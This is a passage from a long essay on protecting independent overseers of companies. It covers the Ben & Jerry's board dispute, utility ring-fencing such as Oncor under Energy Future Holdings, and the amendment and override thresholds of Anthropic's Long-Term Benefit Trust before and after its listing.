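- Two named individuals, acting together, can enforce promises on jobs, wages and the company's presence in Vermont, and Unilever must pay their reasonable legal costs.
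- The foundation can enforce a single $5 million payment due in 2000, but not the yearly contributions.

The section names nobody who can sue over the social mission, the brand or the chief executive. The drafters clearly knew how to give outsiders a right to sue, so a judge would need a good reason to add one they had left out.

The next table sets each step against the agreement. Letters refer to paragraphs of section 6.14.

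| Step | Terms that favour the parent | Terms said to forbid it | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022: West Bank sales resume | Unilever runs operations (j) | The board guards the brand and trademark (f) | Settled in December 2022 |
| 2023–2025: blocked statements | Unilever handles whatever the board does not (j) | The board has primary responsibility for the mission (e) | Dismissed |
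| March 2025: chief executive replaced | Unilever decides (c) | It must first consult in good faith (c) | Dismissed |
| 2025 onwards: foundation funding withheld | The foundation must be "reasonably acceptable" (h) | Contributions "shall continue" (h) | Dismissed |
| December 2025: spin-off | The agreement binds successors (section 9.09) | The directors never agreed to transfer the settlement's duties | Magnum replaces Unilever as main defendant |
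| December 2025: term limit and new code | Directors must accept Unilever's code (j), and Magnum says it amended the bylaws lawfully | No removal unless fellow directors ask (a) | The directors may challenge the new eligibility rules |
| Missed settlement payments | Magnum disputes the facts | The 2022 settlement | May proceed |

Castel has not decided whether anyone broke the agreement. Magnum made the same point about the surviving claims in a statement quoted in *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (Mishra, 2026).

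### Ordinary reform or a dismantled board?

Magnum says it removed nobody. According to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle*, its position is that some directors had served too long and others, including Mittal, had broken company policy or behaved badly, so they could no longer stand for election. Magnum describes the nine-year limit as standard across its business and the changes as good governance that respects the merger agreement. It also argues that the directors gave up any objection by accepting bylaw changes in 2022. The directors reply that the 2022 changes contained no term limits.

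The term limit is easy to defend in principle, since any board needs some turnover and Mittal had served for eighteen years on one that chose its own members. Such limits are usually meant to stop directors from growing too close to management, but that concern hardly applied to directors who had sued their owner twice. A limit that counted only future service would have brought in new people without emptying three seats in two weeks.

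Magnum has a better textual argument about the code. Paragraph (j) requires every director to follow "the Unilever Code of Business Conduct" and doesn't specify an edition. A Magnum spokesperson told Birchall that three directors "chose to make themselves ineligible" by refusing to sign. The directors object that the new code would give Magnum control of their personal phones, but the passage they quote covers only devices used for Magnum's business and looks fairly ordinary. Their stronger argument is that the 2022 settlement used the 2000 code. Paragraph (j) also sets no penalty for refusing to sign, and paragraph (a) doesn't allow a director to be removed for it.

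The merger agreement defines an "Ineligible Director" as a member of the board in 2000 who, for example, refused to sell their shares to Unilever or publicly disparaged the deal. That can't apply to Mittal, who joined seven years later, so Magnum depends on its amended bylaws. The directors cite an 1879 New York case for the rule that a bylaw can't take away a right already secured by contract. As a fallback, they argue that disqualifying directors was a way to get around the ban on removing them. The agreement has no anti-circumvention clause, so for this argument they have to rely on the general duty of good faith implied in contracts under New York law.

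In September 2026 Magnum called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She has sued both companies for defamation. If true, the allegations would be a good reason for her to go, but they would not explain the loss of the other five directors.

Who fills the empty seats matters most. In an ordinary reform, the independent directors would have chosen the successors, as the agreement provides. The directors say that Magnum rejected the successor they chose and told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would appoint all the independent directors from then on. If so, the changes went well beyond ordinary reform, even if each rule looks reasonable on its own. The directors seem to have the better argument about the seats, but the agreement gave the parent company much more discretion over the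 chief executive and the foundation.

A few months before the spin-off, Van den Hoek (2025) compared ways of protecting a company's mission in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*. She found that formal control over board seats had been "surprisingly resilient", and far more resilient than contractual commitments about the parent's behaviour. The seats have since emptied, which is strong evidence against the resilience she reported. Her comparison with contractual commitments has held up better, because the rules on seats are the only part of section 6.14 that the directors can still enforce in court.

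### What to write into the next agreement

The case most clearly supports fixing eligibility rules at signing. The ban on removal was strict, but it did not cover other ways of ending a member's service, and the parent used one of them. An agreement should treat anything that ends a member's service as removal.

Overseers should also sign the agreement. The directors were parties to the 2022 settlement, and they can sue over its missed payments in their own right. They were not parties to the merger agreement, and most of their claims under it failed. One good feature of Section 9.07 is that it lets directors sue after they have lost their seats, because otherwise a firm could end a lawsuit by disqualifying the people who brought it.

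An overseer needs money for litigation before a dispute starts. Settling who could sue and over what took 21 months from the November 2024 complaint, and the foundation may close before a court decides anything more. A promise to reimburse legal costs, like the one made to the two named individuals in 2000, is little help to an overseer that can't pay its lawyers in the meantime. A vague right to ask for resources, which is roughly what OpenAI's safety committee has, is also little help.

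A clause along these lines would cover most of the gaps:

> (1) The Schedule contains the only grounds for disqualifying a member of the overseer and the only code of conduct that members must sign. Changes to either need the overseer's consent. (2) Any act that ends or prevents a member's service counts as removal. (3) The overseer's members choose new members. If none remain, the outside body named in the Schedule chooses them. (4) An independent arbitrator decides allegations of serious misconduct. The member keeps the seat until the arbitrator decides, unless the arbitrator suspends them. (5) The overseer can act only if most of those present are members chosen under paragraph 3. (6) The overseer is a party to this agreement. It may enforce every term, and so may anyone who was a member just before an alleged breach. (7) The company must keep two years of the overseer's budget, and a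 legal reserve of the amount in the Schedule, in an account that only the overseer can draw on.

At Ben & Jerry's, this would have kept the three long-serving directors in place and sent the allegations against Mittal to an arbitrator. The directors could also have sued over the blocked statements and Stever's removal. They might still have lost the claim about Stever, because the agreement gave them only a right to be consulted. A separate clause would have to protect managers who cooperate with the overseer, but firms can nearly always find another reason to replace a chief executive.

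The clause also has drawbacks. Members who choose their own successors and sue the company with its own money answer to almost nobody, and the arbitrator can deal with misconduct but not with poor judgement. A buyer would pay less for a company on these terms, or refuse to buy it. Founders can reduce these drawbacks by putting a term limit in the Schedule from the start. With seven seats and a nine-year limit, they can stagger the terms so that no more than one member reaches the limit in any year.

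## Separating the protected body from its parent company

An overseer can lose power over a company even if it keeps its seats, staff and budget. The parent may sell the company, borrow against it or move its important work to an affiliate. For example, Ben & Jerry's directors came under a new parent company when Unilever spun off its ice-cream business.

Utility regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because a town still needs electricity when the group that owns its power lines goes bankrupt. They usually ring-fence the utility. The *Report on Ring-Fencing*, which Utah's regulator has on file, lists most of the barriers below.

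| Barrier | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Separate books, bank accounts and credit ratings | The parent hides transfers, or lenders charge the utility for the parent's risks |
| Independent directors | The parent's managers make the utility's decisions |
| Limits on dividends | The parent drains the utility's cash |
| No loans to affiliates, and no guarantees for them | The utility pays for an affiliate's failure |
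| No cross-default | A missed payment by the parent puts the utility's own loans in default |
| A special share or director vote for bankruptcy | The parent takes a solvent utility into bankruptcy with it |
| Regulatory approval of a change of control | A new owner buys the utility and takes down the other barriers |

### Oncor and the 2007 buyout

Oncor runs the largest network of power lines in Texas. In October 2007, the investment firms KKR and TPG and the private equity arm of Goldman Sachs bought Oncor's parent, TXU, for $45 billion. They borrowed much of the money and renamed the parent Energy Future Holdings.

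The state's utility commission could not veto the purchase. Texas gave it that power in 2007, but the Texas Utilities Code's *Consideration and Approval of Certain Transactions* exempts deals signed before April of that year, apparently including this one. The commission could only enforce what the buyers promised. They filed a settlement with its staff, several cities and large customers two weeks after the deal closed, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order on Rehearing* made the terms binding:

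- Oncor got a new holding company above it, and both had boards with a majority of independent directors. These directors had to be independent even of the banks that financed the buyout, until the banks had sold the debt.
- Oncor's board alone decided on dividends, which could not exceed net income through 2012.
- Oncor's debt could not exceed the share of its capital that the commission assumed when setting prices, then 60%.
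- Oncor could not lend to the group, borrow from it, share its credit lines or pledge assets for it.

In November 2008 Oncor also sold a 19.75% stake to an outside investor, Texas Transmission, which could veto dividends and, in some circumstances, budgets. Texas Transmission had its own money at stake, so it had a reason to object if the parent took too much.

Oncor was legally and financially separate from its parent but still depended on it commercially. Oncor Electric Delivery Holdings reported that 36% of its 2010 revenue came from the parent's competitive businesses. The 2008 order partly covered this risk. If Oncor lost its investment-grade rating with two of the three main agencies, the buyers had to make the group's electricity retailer post a $170 million letter of credit to secure what it owed Oncor.

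### Which barrier did what

Energy Future Holdings had bet on high natural gas prices, but prices fell. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2014 with $42 billion of debt, according to Fortune (2016). *Energy Future files for bankruptcy, company splitting up* (2014) puts everything the group owed at $49.7 billion, against $36.5 billion in assets. Over 70 of the group's companies filed, but Oncor did not.

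| Barrier | Effect on Oncor |
|---|---|
| No loans, guarantees or pledges for the group | Oncor owed none of the $42 billion |
| Limit on Oncor's own debt | The buyers could not move their debt into Oncor, which owed about $6.5 billion in 2017 |
| Board control of dividends | Oncor invested $6–7 billion in five years and funded the equity part from its own profits |
| A holding company with an independent board | The company two levels above Oncor filed for bankruptcy, but the one directly above it did not |
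| No recovery of bankruptcy costs | Oncor could not pass them on to its customers |

The commission later called the ring-fence "critical", but it was judging its own work. Oncor was also the only one of the group's three main businesses that consistently made money, so creditors had good reason to keep it healthy and sell it. The ring-fence probably mattered most before 2014, when a parent short of cash would have been tempted to take more from its one reliable business.

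### Three bids for the same company

The parent's creditors now needed a buyer for its 80% stake in Oncor, and this time the commission had the right to approve or reject the sale. But under the Texas Utilities Code, a deal counts as approved if the commission hasn't decided within 180 days, a deadline it can extend by 60 days. An overseer with few staff should not accept a clause like that, because deals it doesn't have time to review would be approved by default.

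The Hunt family of Dallas bid first, with a plan worth roughly $18 billion to split Oncor in two and turn part of it into a real estate investment trust, which would pay almost no federal income tax. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the plan in March 2016, with conditions. As long as the companies above Oncor had any material debt, a majority of Oncor's disinterested directors had to consent to a dividend, a sale or a bankruptcy filing. The parent's lenders also had to acknowledge in writing that they could not take control of Oncor without the commission's approval.

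The bid failed over money. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Regulators Approve Oncor Deal, But Uncertainty Persists* (2016) reports that the commission did not decide whether customers would get part of about $250 million a year in tax savings. Donna Nelson, the commission's chair, warned her colleagues that they were adding so many restrictions that they might as well reject the deal. The deal had collapsed by May, and The Texas Tribune (2016) described the tax savings as the biggest sticking point.

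NextEra, a Florida energy group, offered $9.8 billion for the 80% stake, most of it borrowed. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order* (2017) calculates that the group would have had about $45 billion of debt after the purchase, and that Oncor's revenue would have had to support about 15% of it, or nearly $7 billion. NextEra wanted to remove the minority investor's vetoes and the limits on its own power to appoint and dismiss most directors. It said it would not buy Oncor if either remained, because it needed enough control to link the two companies' credit ratings. The only benefit it quantified for customers was worth at most $3.2 million a year for four years, and the commission rejected the deal.

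Sempra, a California energy company, then bought the stake for $9.45 billion and kept the ring-fence. Its price was $350 million, or less than 4%, below NextEra's offer. The bids differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a strong ring-fence need not reduce a company's price by much.

### What Sempra agreed to, and for how long

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order* (2018) made the ring-fence stronger than it was in 2007. It required Sempra to pay off all debt at the two old holding companies above Oncor and keep them debt-free. Seven of Oncor's thirteen directors must have had no material relationship with Sempra or any other owner for ten years, and directors who meet this test choose their successors. Sempra appoints only two directors. If any of the three main credit rating agencies rates Oncor's secured debt below BBB, Oncor must stop paying dividends until the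 commission allows them again. Nobody can change the boards' size, composition or rights without the commission's approval.

Sempra kept some power over Oncor. Both of its directors on Oncor's board must agree to the appointment or removal of Oncor's chief executive, and Oncor cannot file for bankruptcy without Sempra's written consent. The consent requirement protects the owner's investment but does not stop an owner that wants Oncor to file, so the board's independent majority has to prevent such a filing.

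The order also repeats a weakness that aggregation rules are meant to fix. A majority of the disinterested directors must approve any budget for investment or maintenance that differs by more than 10% from the previous one. Cuts of 10% a year would never trigger this vote, but after five years they would leave only 59% of the original budget. The order also required at least $7.5 billion of investment over five years, but this requirement expired at the end of 2022.

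Other terms have also expired. For five years, Oncor had to report on its compliance annually, and Sempra had to pay up to $300,000 for the commission's consultants whenever it asked to change the order. Since 2023, the commission has therefore had less information and no guaranteed budget for experts if an owner asks for looser terms. The Texas Lawbook reported in 2018 that Sempra's chief executive hoped regulators would one day trust the company enough to remove a key part of the ring-fence. The structure has survived so far. According to Oncor (2026), most of its directors are still disinterested, and Texas Transmission still owned 19.75% of the company in February 2026.

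### Portland General under Enron

Oregon had faced an even more reckless parent in the energy trader Enron, which bought Portland General, the state's largest investor-owned electric utility, in 1997. *Briefing on Ring-Fencing*, Bryan Conway's presentation for Oregon's utility regulator, lists the conditions the regulator attached to the purchase. Portland General had to hold at least 48% of its capital in equity, have a separate credit rating for its long-term debt, and tell the regulator in advance about certain dividends to Enron.

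Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. By February 2004, 180 companies connected with it had also filed, but the utility Portland General had not. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order on Enron's reorganisation (SEC, 2004) records Enron's explanation that the 1997 conditions had insulated the utility.

Portland General added another barrier in 2002, after Enron's collapse. It issued a "golden share", with a face value of $1, whose independent holder alone could decide whether the utility would file for voluntary bankruptcy. Enron's creditors had reason to accept this, since the utility would sell for more with a good credit rating. A golden share cannot stop creditors from forcing a company into bankruptcy, so regulators also want lenders to promise not to do this.

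Enron's bankruptcy estate still owned Portland General's shares, so the ring-fence could not determine who would own the utility next. TPG, then called Texas Pacific Group, tried to buy it, but Oregon rejected the purchase in 2005. Public Citizen, a consumer group, welcomed the decision, citing the heavy debt involved and TPG's short-term interest. Two years later, TPG helped to buy TXU.

Conway cautions that nobody knows how much of Portland General's safety came from the conditions and how much from the regulator's reputation for supporting its utilities. The same caution applies to Texas.

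### When the trouble starts inside the ring-fence

The California utility Pacific Gas and Electric went bankrupt in April 2001, but its parent, PG&E Corporation, did not. The state's utility commission had allowed the utility to form this holding company in 1996, on the condition that the parent's board give "first priority" to the utility's capital needs. Wholesale electricity prices then rose sharply while the state kept retail prices frozen, and the utility ran up about $9 billion in costs it could not recover from customers.

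The parent did not rescue the utility. In the months before the bankruptcy, it ring-fenced its unregulated energy business to protect that business from the utility's creditors. In 2002 the commission decided that the condition could require a parent to put money into its utility, which the parent disputed. Two years later a state appeals court held that the commission could enforce its conditions against holding companies, but that it was too early to rule on what "first priority" meant. Eight years after the parent accepted the condition, whether the condition had required a rescue was still unsettled. A fixed sum or a formula would have been much easier to enforce.

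Thames Water supplies London and the surrounding area. Its licence requires it to operate almost as if it were a separate listed company, with independent directors and an investment-grade credit rating, but the licence set no firm limit on debt. From 2006 to 2017, under owners led by the Australian bank Macquarie, its debt rose from about £3.4 billion to nearly £11 billion while it paid large dividends. By 2025 it owed nearly £20 billion.

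Thames Water's ring-fence gave it some protection when its parent, Kemble, defaulted in April 2024. The water company kept operating and did not have to pay Kemble's lenders. But it already owed most of the group's debt itself. It lost its investment-grade rating that July, which automatically blocked dividends, long after most of the money had left the company.

In May 2025 the regulator, Ofwat, fined Thames Water £122.7 million, of which £18.2 million was for dividends that its performance did not justify. The company was by then relying on an emergency loan of up to £3 billion. KKR dropped out of a rescue that June, which left the senior lenders as the main candidates to take over.

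The clearest difference between Thames Water and Oncor is a limit on debt. Both had independent directors and separate books, but only Oncor's regulator capped how much of its capital could be debt. In California, the main failure was that the utility paid higher prices than it could charge, which a stronger ring-fence could not have corrected.

### The 1935 Act and its repeal

For seventy years, US federal law limited who could own a utility. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935, after pyramids of holding companies collapsed in the Depression. The Act generally confined each group to one connected utility system and closely related businesses. Groups had to register with the SEC and get its approval to issue securities or buy other utilities. A parent could not borrow from its own utilities.

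The Act also had wide exemptions, mainly for groups that operated largely within one state, such as PG&E's. Enron claimed an exemption simply by filing for it. The SEC did not reject Enron's later applications until December 2003, two years after the bankruptcy. The Act's strict rule had done little because the SEC took so long to decide whether it applied.

In the 1990s, SEC staff recommended repealing the Act, provided that state regulators could see holding companies' books and federal officials could audit dealings between affiliates. Congress repealed it in 2005, effective February 2006. Congress also gave federal and state energy regulators access to the books and strengthened federal review of mergers, but removed the general limits on owners' other businesses and on the structure of their groups.

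Public Citizen argued that without the Act, Oregon probably could not have refused TPG. This seems overstated, since Oregon had its own law requiring approval before anyone gained influence over a utility. The Act also might not have stopped the TXU buyout, because TXU operated mainly in Texas. But its repeal left more to the states. Where a state had no approval right, as in Texas in early 2007, protection depended on what the buyer was willing to promise.

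### What an AI overseer would need to keep

An AI company's overseer has more reason to worry about losing the people, computers and records it relies on than about dividends. A merger can put all of these under new management. A stock-market listing brings in shareholders who may want the money for oversight spent elsewhere. If the company transfers a model to an affiliate, the overseer may keep all its rights over the company even though the affiliate now does the work.

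| What the overseer needs | How it could lose it | Term to write in |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who test models and can pause a release | The new parent merges them into a group-wide team | The covered company employs them, and their pay does not depend on the parent's results |
| Computing for safety tests | The parent gives the chips to a product team | A fixed allotment, binding on whoever owns the data centre |
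| Incident data, including logs and near misses | An affiliate runs the model and keeps its own records | Direct access to the records of every company that runs the model, with copies the parent can't delete |
| Contract rights, such as approval of releases | The recipient of the model never signed the agreement | No transfer until the recipient signs |

The term on pay comes from the Sempra order, which forbids Oncor from linking any employee's pay to Sempra's performance. It would be hard to apply at an AI company, where shares are a large part of most employees' pay. But OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to oppose their own board in 2023, so at least the safety testers should not be paid in shares. The term on incident data extends to technical records the Texas commission's right to inspect Sempra's books when it reviews dealings between Sempra and Oncor.

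Each of these terms should take effect before the transaction closes. If the transaction is a stock market listing, the company would have to confirm in its share documents that the overseer keeps its rights, as critics have asked OpenAI to do for its nonprofit's Class N shares.

### Testing the terms on xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's form of PBC. It had dropped that status by 9 May 2024, but this became public only in August 2025. In March 2025 it merged with Musk's social network, X, in a deal that valued X at $33 billion, net of $12 billion of debt. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026.

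Strictly speaking, no oversight eroded here, because xAI had no outside overseer. Benefit corporation laws generally let only directors and shareholders enforce the stated benefit. The case still shows what a ring-fence would have had to catch.

A simple notice clause would have revealed the loss of benefit status about fifteen months earlier, and an approval right could have prevented it. The merger with X would have raised the same question Texas asked about NextEra, which was how much of another business's debt the protected company would have to support. Independent directors would also have mattered, because Musk controlled both sides of the deal.

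SpaceX's acquisition of xAI is the hardest test for these clauses. Musk controlled xAI before and after it, so a clause that covered only a "change of control" might not have applied. The Texas law avoids this problem because it also requires approval when at least 50% of a utility's stock changes hands, even if the same person stays in control. An AI agreement should copy that wording and also cover transfers of models, staff or computing, which can happen without a sale of shares.

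Even with approval rights, an overseer would have had trouble keeping xAI's safety work separate once SpaceX owned the data centres and paid the staff. The overseer would have needed guarantees on staff and computing from the start, when xAI was small and its founder still wanted benefit corporation status.

### Where the comparison with utilities fails

Oncor's power lines cannot leave Texas, and the 2018 order keeps its headquarters and management in Dallas. But a company can copy an AI model to an affiliate abroad in hours, and because the original stays in place, an inventory of assets would show nothing missing. The overseer's rights therefore have to cover every copy of a model as well as the company that built it.

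Texas also has a permanent commission that sets Oncor's prices, audits its accounts and can go to court or impose penalties if Oncor breaks the order. Sempra knows it will need that commission's goodwill for decades. Most AI companies have no equivalent regulator, and an overseer created by contract has only the powers and money the contract gives it.

The most important difference between Oncor and an AI developer may be that Oncor's customers have no other power lines to choose from, so the company earns steady profits and can invest without its parent's help. An AI developer that is still losing money needs constant funding from investors or a parent, and a ban on loans from affiliates could put it out of business. For such a company, the overseer should worry less about cash flowing up to the parent than about the parent threatening to cut off cash or computing. Two or three years of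 funding for safety work, paid in advance, would do more good than a limit on dividends.

Regulators who ring-fence a utility also assume that the protected company is sound and that the danger comes from its owners. At an AI company, the danger may come from the models it builds, and separating the company from its parent does not reduce that danger. The overseer still needs the power to stop a release, whoever owns the company.

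## Deciding who may amend the agreement or override the overseer

An approval right or a ring-fence lasts only until someone with the authority to remove it does so. That authority usually comes from the amendment rule. Some agreements also contain an override, which lets someone act against the overseer's wishes. The mildest overrides reverse a single decision, stronger ones replace the overseer's members, and the most drastic abolish the overseer.

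Drafters have five main ways to make amendment harder, and they can combine them.

| Rule | Protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer must consent | The firm and its owners rewriting the terms by themselves | A stubborn overseer can block a necessary change |
| A supermajority of owners must agree | A narrow majority pushing a change through | Little protection if the change would make all the owners richer |
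| A court or regulator must approve | The firm and the overseer privately agreeing to weaken the terms | Months of delay, and a result that may depend on who runs the regulator |
| Owners must vote twice, some months apart | Decisions made in a panic | The firm can't quickly fix an urgent mistake |
| The threshold rises over time | Changes made late, when more is at stake | The firm has a reason to make its changes early |

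The first rule is the most common, and OpenAI's memorandum with California relies on it. It does little when an overseer agrees to a series of small changes that gradually weaken it, so it is useful to require outside approval as well. Texas requires such approval before anyone changes the boards of the power company Oncor.

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors gave in within days. A rule that made them wait three months might have kept them on the board, but the company might also have lost nearly all its staff, who were threatening to leave at once.

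### The trust's design in 2023

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust combines several of these rules. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the structure, which they helped draft as the company's outside lawyers. Five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic hold Class T shares, a special class that lets them elect some of the company's directors. They would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

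Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They receive advance notice of some major decisions and can ask for information, though the company may refuse for reasons such as customer confidentiality. They can't stop the release of a model themselves, but they choose the directors who could.

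Morley and colleagues list three routes for changing the trust's powers:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree. This route closes once the trust can elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders agrees, without the trustees.

Closing the second route was sensible, because a trust that picks most of the directors would be making an agreement with its own appointees. The third route is the override, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe", explaining that few people get a structure like this right on the first try. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, since the company would have more experience and more would be at stake.

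The trust agreement also lets the company enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. Anthropic and its investors can therefore sue the body that oversees them, but the lawyers mention nobody who could sue on the public's behalf. The directors of Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, lacked the right to sue their parent company over most of its promises.

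### The thresholds in the charter

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large the supermajority had to be. In 2024 a critical blog obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and published the figures. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could approve a change to the trust's powers in either of two ways:

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
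|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by group | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the first investors' (Series A) shares, and of later investors' voting shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of Series A and 75% of later investors' shares |
| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

Neither route counts Class T or non-voting shares. The seven founders own about 240 million shares each, so four of them could have supplied the founders' majority before November 2025. After that, the founders' vote required six of them, so any two could block a change by this route. The combined vote didn't require the founders' support, but anyone with just over 15% of the votes could block it. The founders together own roughly a tenth of the company's shares, but they held a larger portion of the votes because some investors' shares carry no vote.

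Besides stockholder approval, the charter required approval from at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a five-seat board. Once the trust had elected three directors, the other two would need the support of two of them. If the same rule applied to the later seven-seat board, six directors would have to agree, including at least three of the trust's four. The trust can also remove directors it has elected, so it could replace any of them who was about to vote against it.

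This comes close to a veto, which is hard to reconcile with a failsafe that works without the trustees' consent. The most likely explanation is that the failsafe is in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) read the charter as Anthropic amended it that September and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. AI Lab Watch had already concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the unpublished agreement.

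The charter also gave the trust five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with half or more of the votes. That is short even compared with the 21 days' notice that OpenAI gives California. The trust might be able to replace a director in five days, but it would have little time to find a good one.

### A majority that lasted a few weeks

The trust was slow to use its powers. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but the company did not announce one until May 2024. By AI Lab Watch's reading, the trust could have chosen a majority of the board from November 2024. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it gave them a fourth of the seven seats by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

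One of the four directors chosen by the trust, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. As loops points out, the trust had not replaced Kreps by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. So for at least four months, the management that the trust oversees had the deciding vote on an evenly split board.

This happened without anyone amending or overriding anything. A drafter could prevent it by letting the overseer's remaining directors cast the empty seat's vote, or by suspending the chief executive's power to break ties while one of the overseer's seats is vacant.

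The trustees have changed as well. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in October 2026. One seat was empty, and the other three belonged to a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The original trustees had included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research centre.

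### What the listing changed

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $94 billion in all, Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed. Two months earlier, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had reported that the company was asking its shareholders to give the founders collective control of most corporate matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed in October, set out five classes of stock:

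| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes however many shares exist |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
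| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The terms were the same in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the offering closed.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a majority of the founders decides how to vote the single Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportion as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Four of the seven founders can therefore control 50.1% of the general votes today, and if only three remained, two could. They would not need to own much of Anthropic, and all seven have pledged to give away 80% of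 their equity.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The next table compares this with the stockholder votes that the 2024 charter required starting in November 2025, but leaves out the board's separate 75% vote.

| Coalition | Under the 2024 charter | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders alone | No, unless they held 85% of the votes | No, they need the employees |
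| Founders and employees | No, unless they held 85% of the votes | Yes |
| Founders and most other investors | Yes, if each group reached its threshold | Depends on whether the employees' vote is essential |
| Investors without the founders | Only with 85% of the votes | Not through general votes, since the founders have 50.1% |

How hard this would be for the founders depends on the size of the employee majority required. Half of those who vote would be much easier to get than two-thirds of all staff. Anyone writing a baseline for the trust should copy the majority requirement and the definition of an employee word for word from the charter.

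The new stock also shows why a percentage alone is a poor safeguard. Suppose Anthropic had kept the 85% rule and counted Class F among the votes. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points out of the public's 49.9, or about 70% of the public's votes. Without the founders, nobody could reach 85%. The threshold in the charter would be unchanged, but a different group of people could meet it.

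The listing made the trust stronger against outside investors. A hedge fund that bought every Class A share on the market could not abolish it or outvote the founders. But the trust is probably weaker against the founders, who used to need the agreement of investors with their own money at stake and their own lawyers, and now need only the agreement of people who work for them. Employees who joined Anthropic for its mission might refuse, and they may well understand the risks better than investors do. But OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023, and no one at Anthropic knows how its own staff would vote if the company's future were in doubt.

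Whether this was a good trade depends on which danger the trust is meant to guard against. Anthropic's 2023 announcement was mostly about pressure from stockholders' financial interests, and the new structure is an improvement by that standard. But an oversight agreement exists to check management, and at Anthropic the founders are the management.

The balance will change again when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that the board would then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. Staggered terms make a takeover slower. If the trust ever loses its Class T share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit, according to the same article. However, no overseer would be left to enforce that duty.

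Because the trust, a single shareholder, can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the trust, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum before anyone outside the company had seen the thresholds. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

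AI Lab Watch later examined the charter and answered part of this. It judged that the thresholds were fairly low until November 2025, but could not say how hard they would be to meet after that because it didn't know who held the various kinds of voting stock. It thought the requirement for 75% of the board would protect the trust well against changes to the charter. It found no major problems and called this a small positive update, but it still could not see what the trust agreement allowed.

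Later events have made it harder to call the trust "powerless." It has chosen four directors, and two of them, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed for its listing. Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares to remove the trust, though those shares generally become voting stock if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders thought the trust's position important enough to give themselves a separate source of control.

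But the trust has no public record of opposing the company. Its directors may have changed decisions in private, or there may have been no serious conflict so far. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from a trust that avoids conflict because it knows the founders could remove it. A threat to override can work without anyone carrying it out, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of the power's effect.

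Publishing the trust agreement would settle much of the argument. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus already denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

### Fried and Reiter's defence of the override

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that the override is the best part of the design, at least for investors. They start from a conflict at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both raise money from people who want profit, then let self-appointed "guardians" decide how much of it to give up for a mission.

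These guardians answer to nobody who can replace them, and a company can't easily pay them for success because "benefiting humanity" is too open-ended to measure. Most critics expect them to be too weak and give in to investors, staff or founders. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much. The worst case, which they call "double trouble", is a decision that harms investors and defeats the guardians' own purpose.

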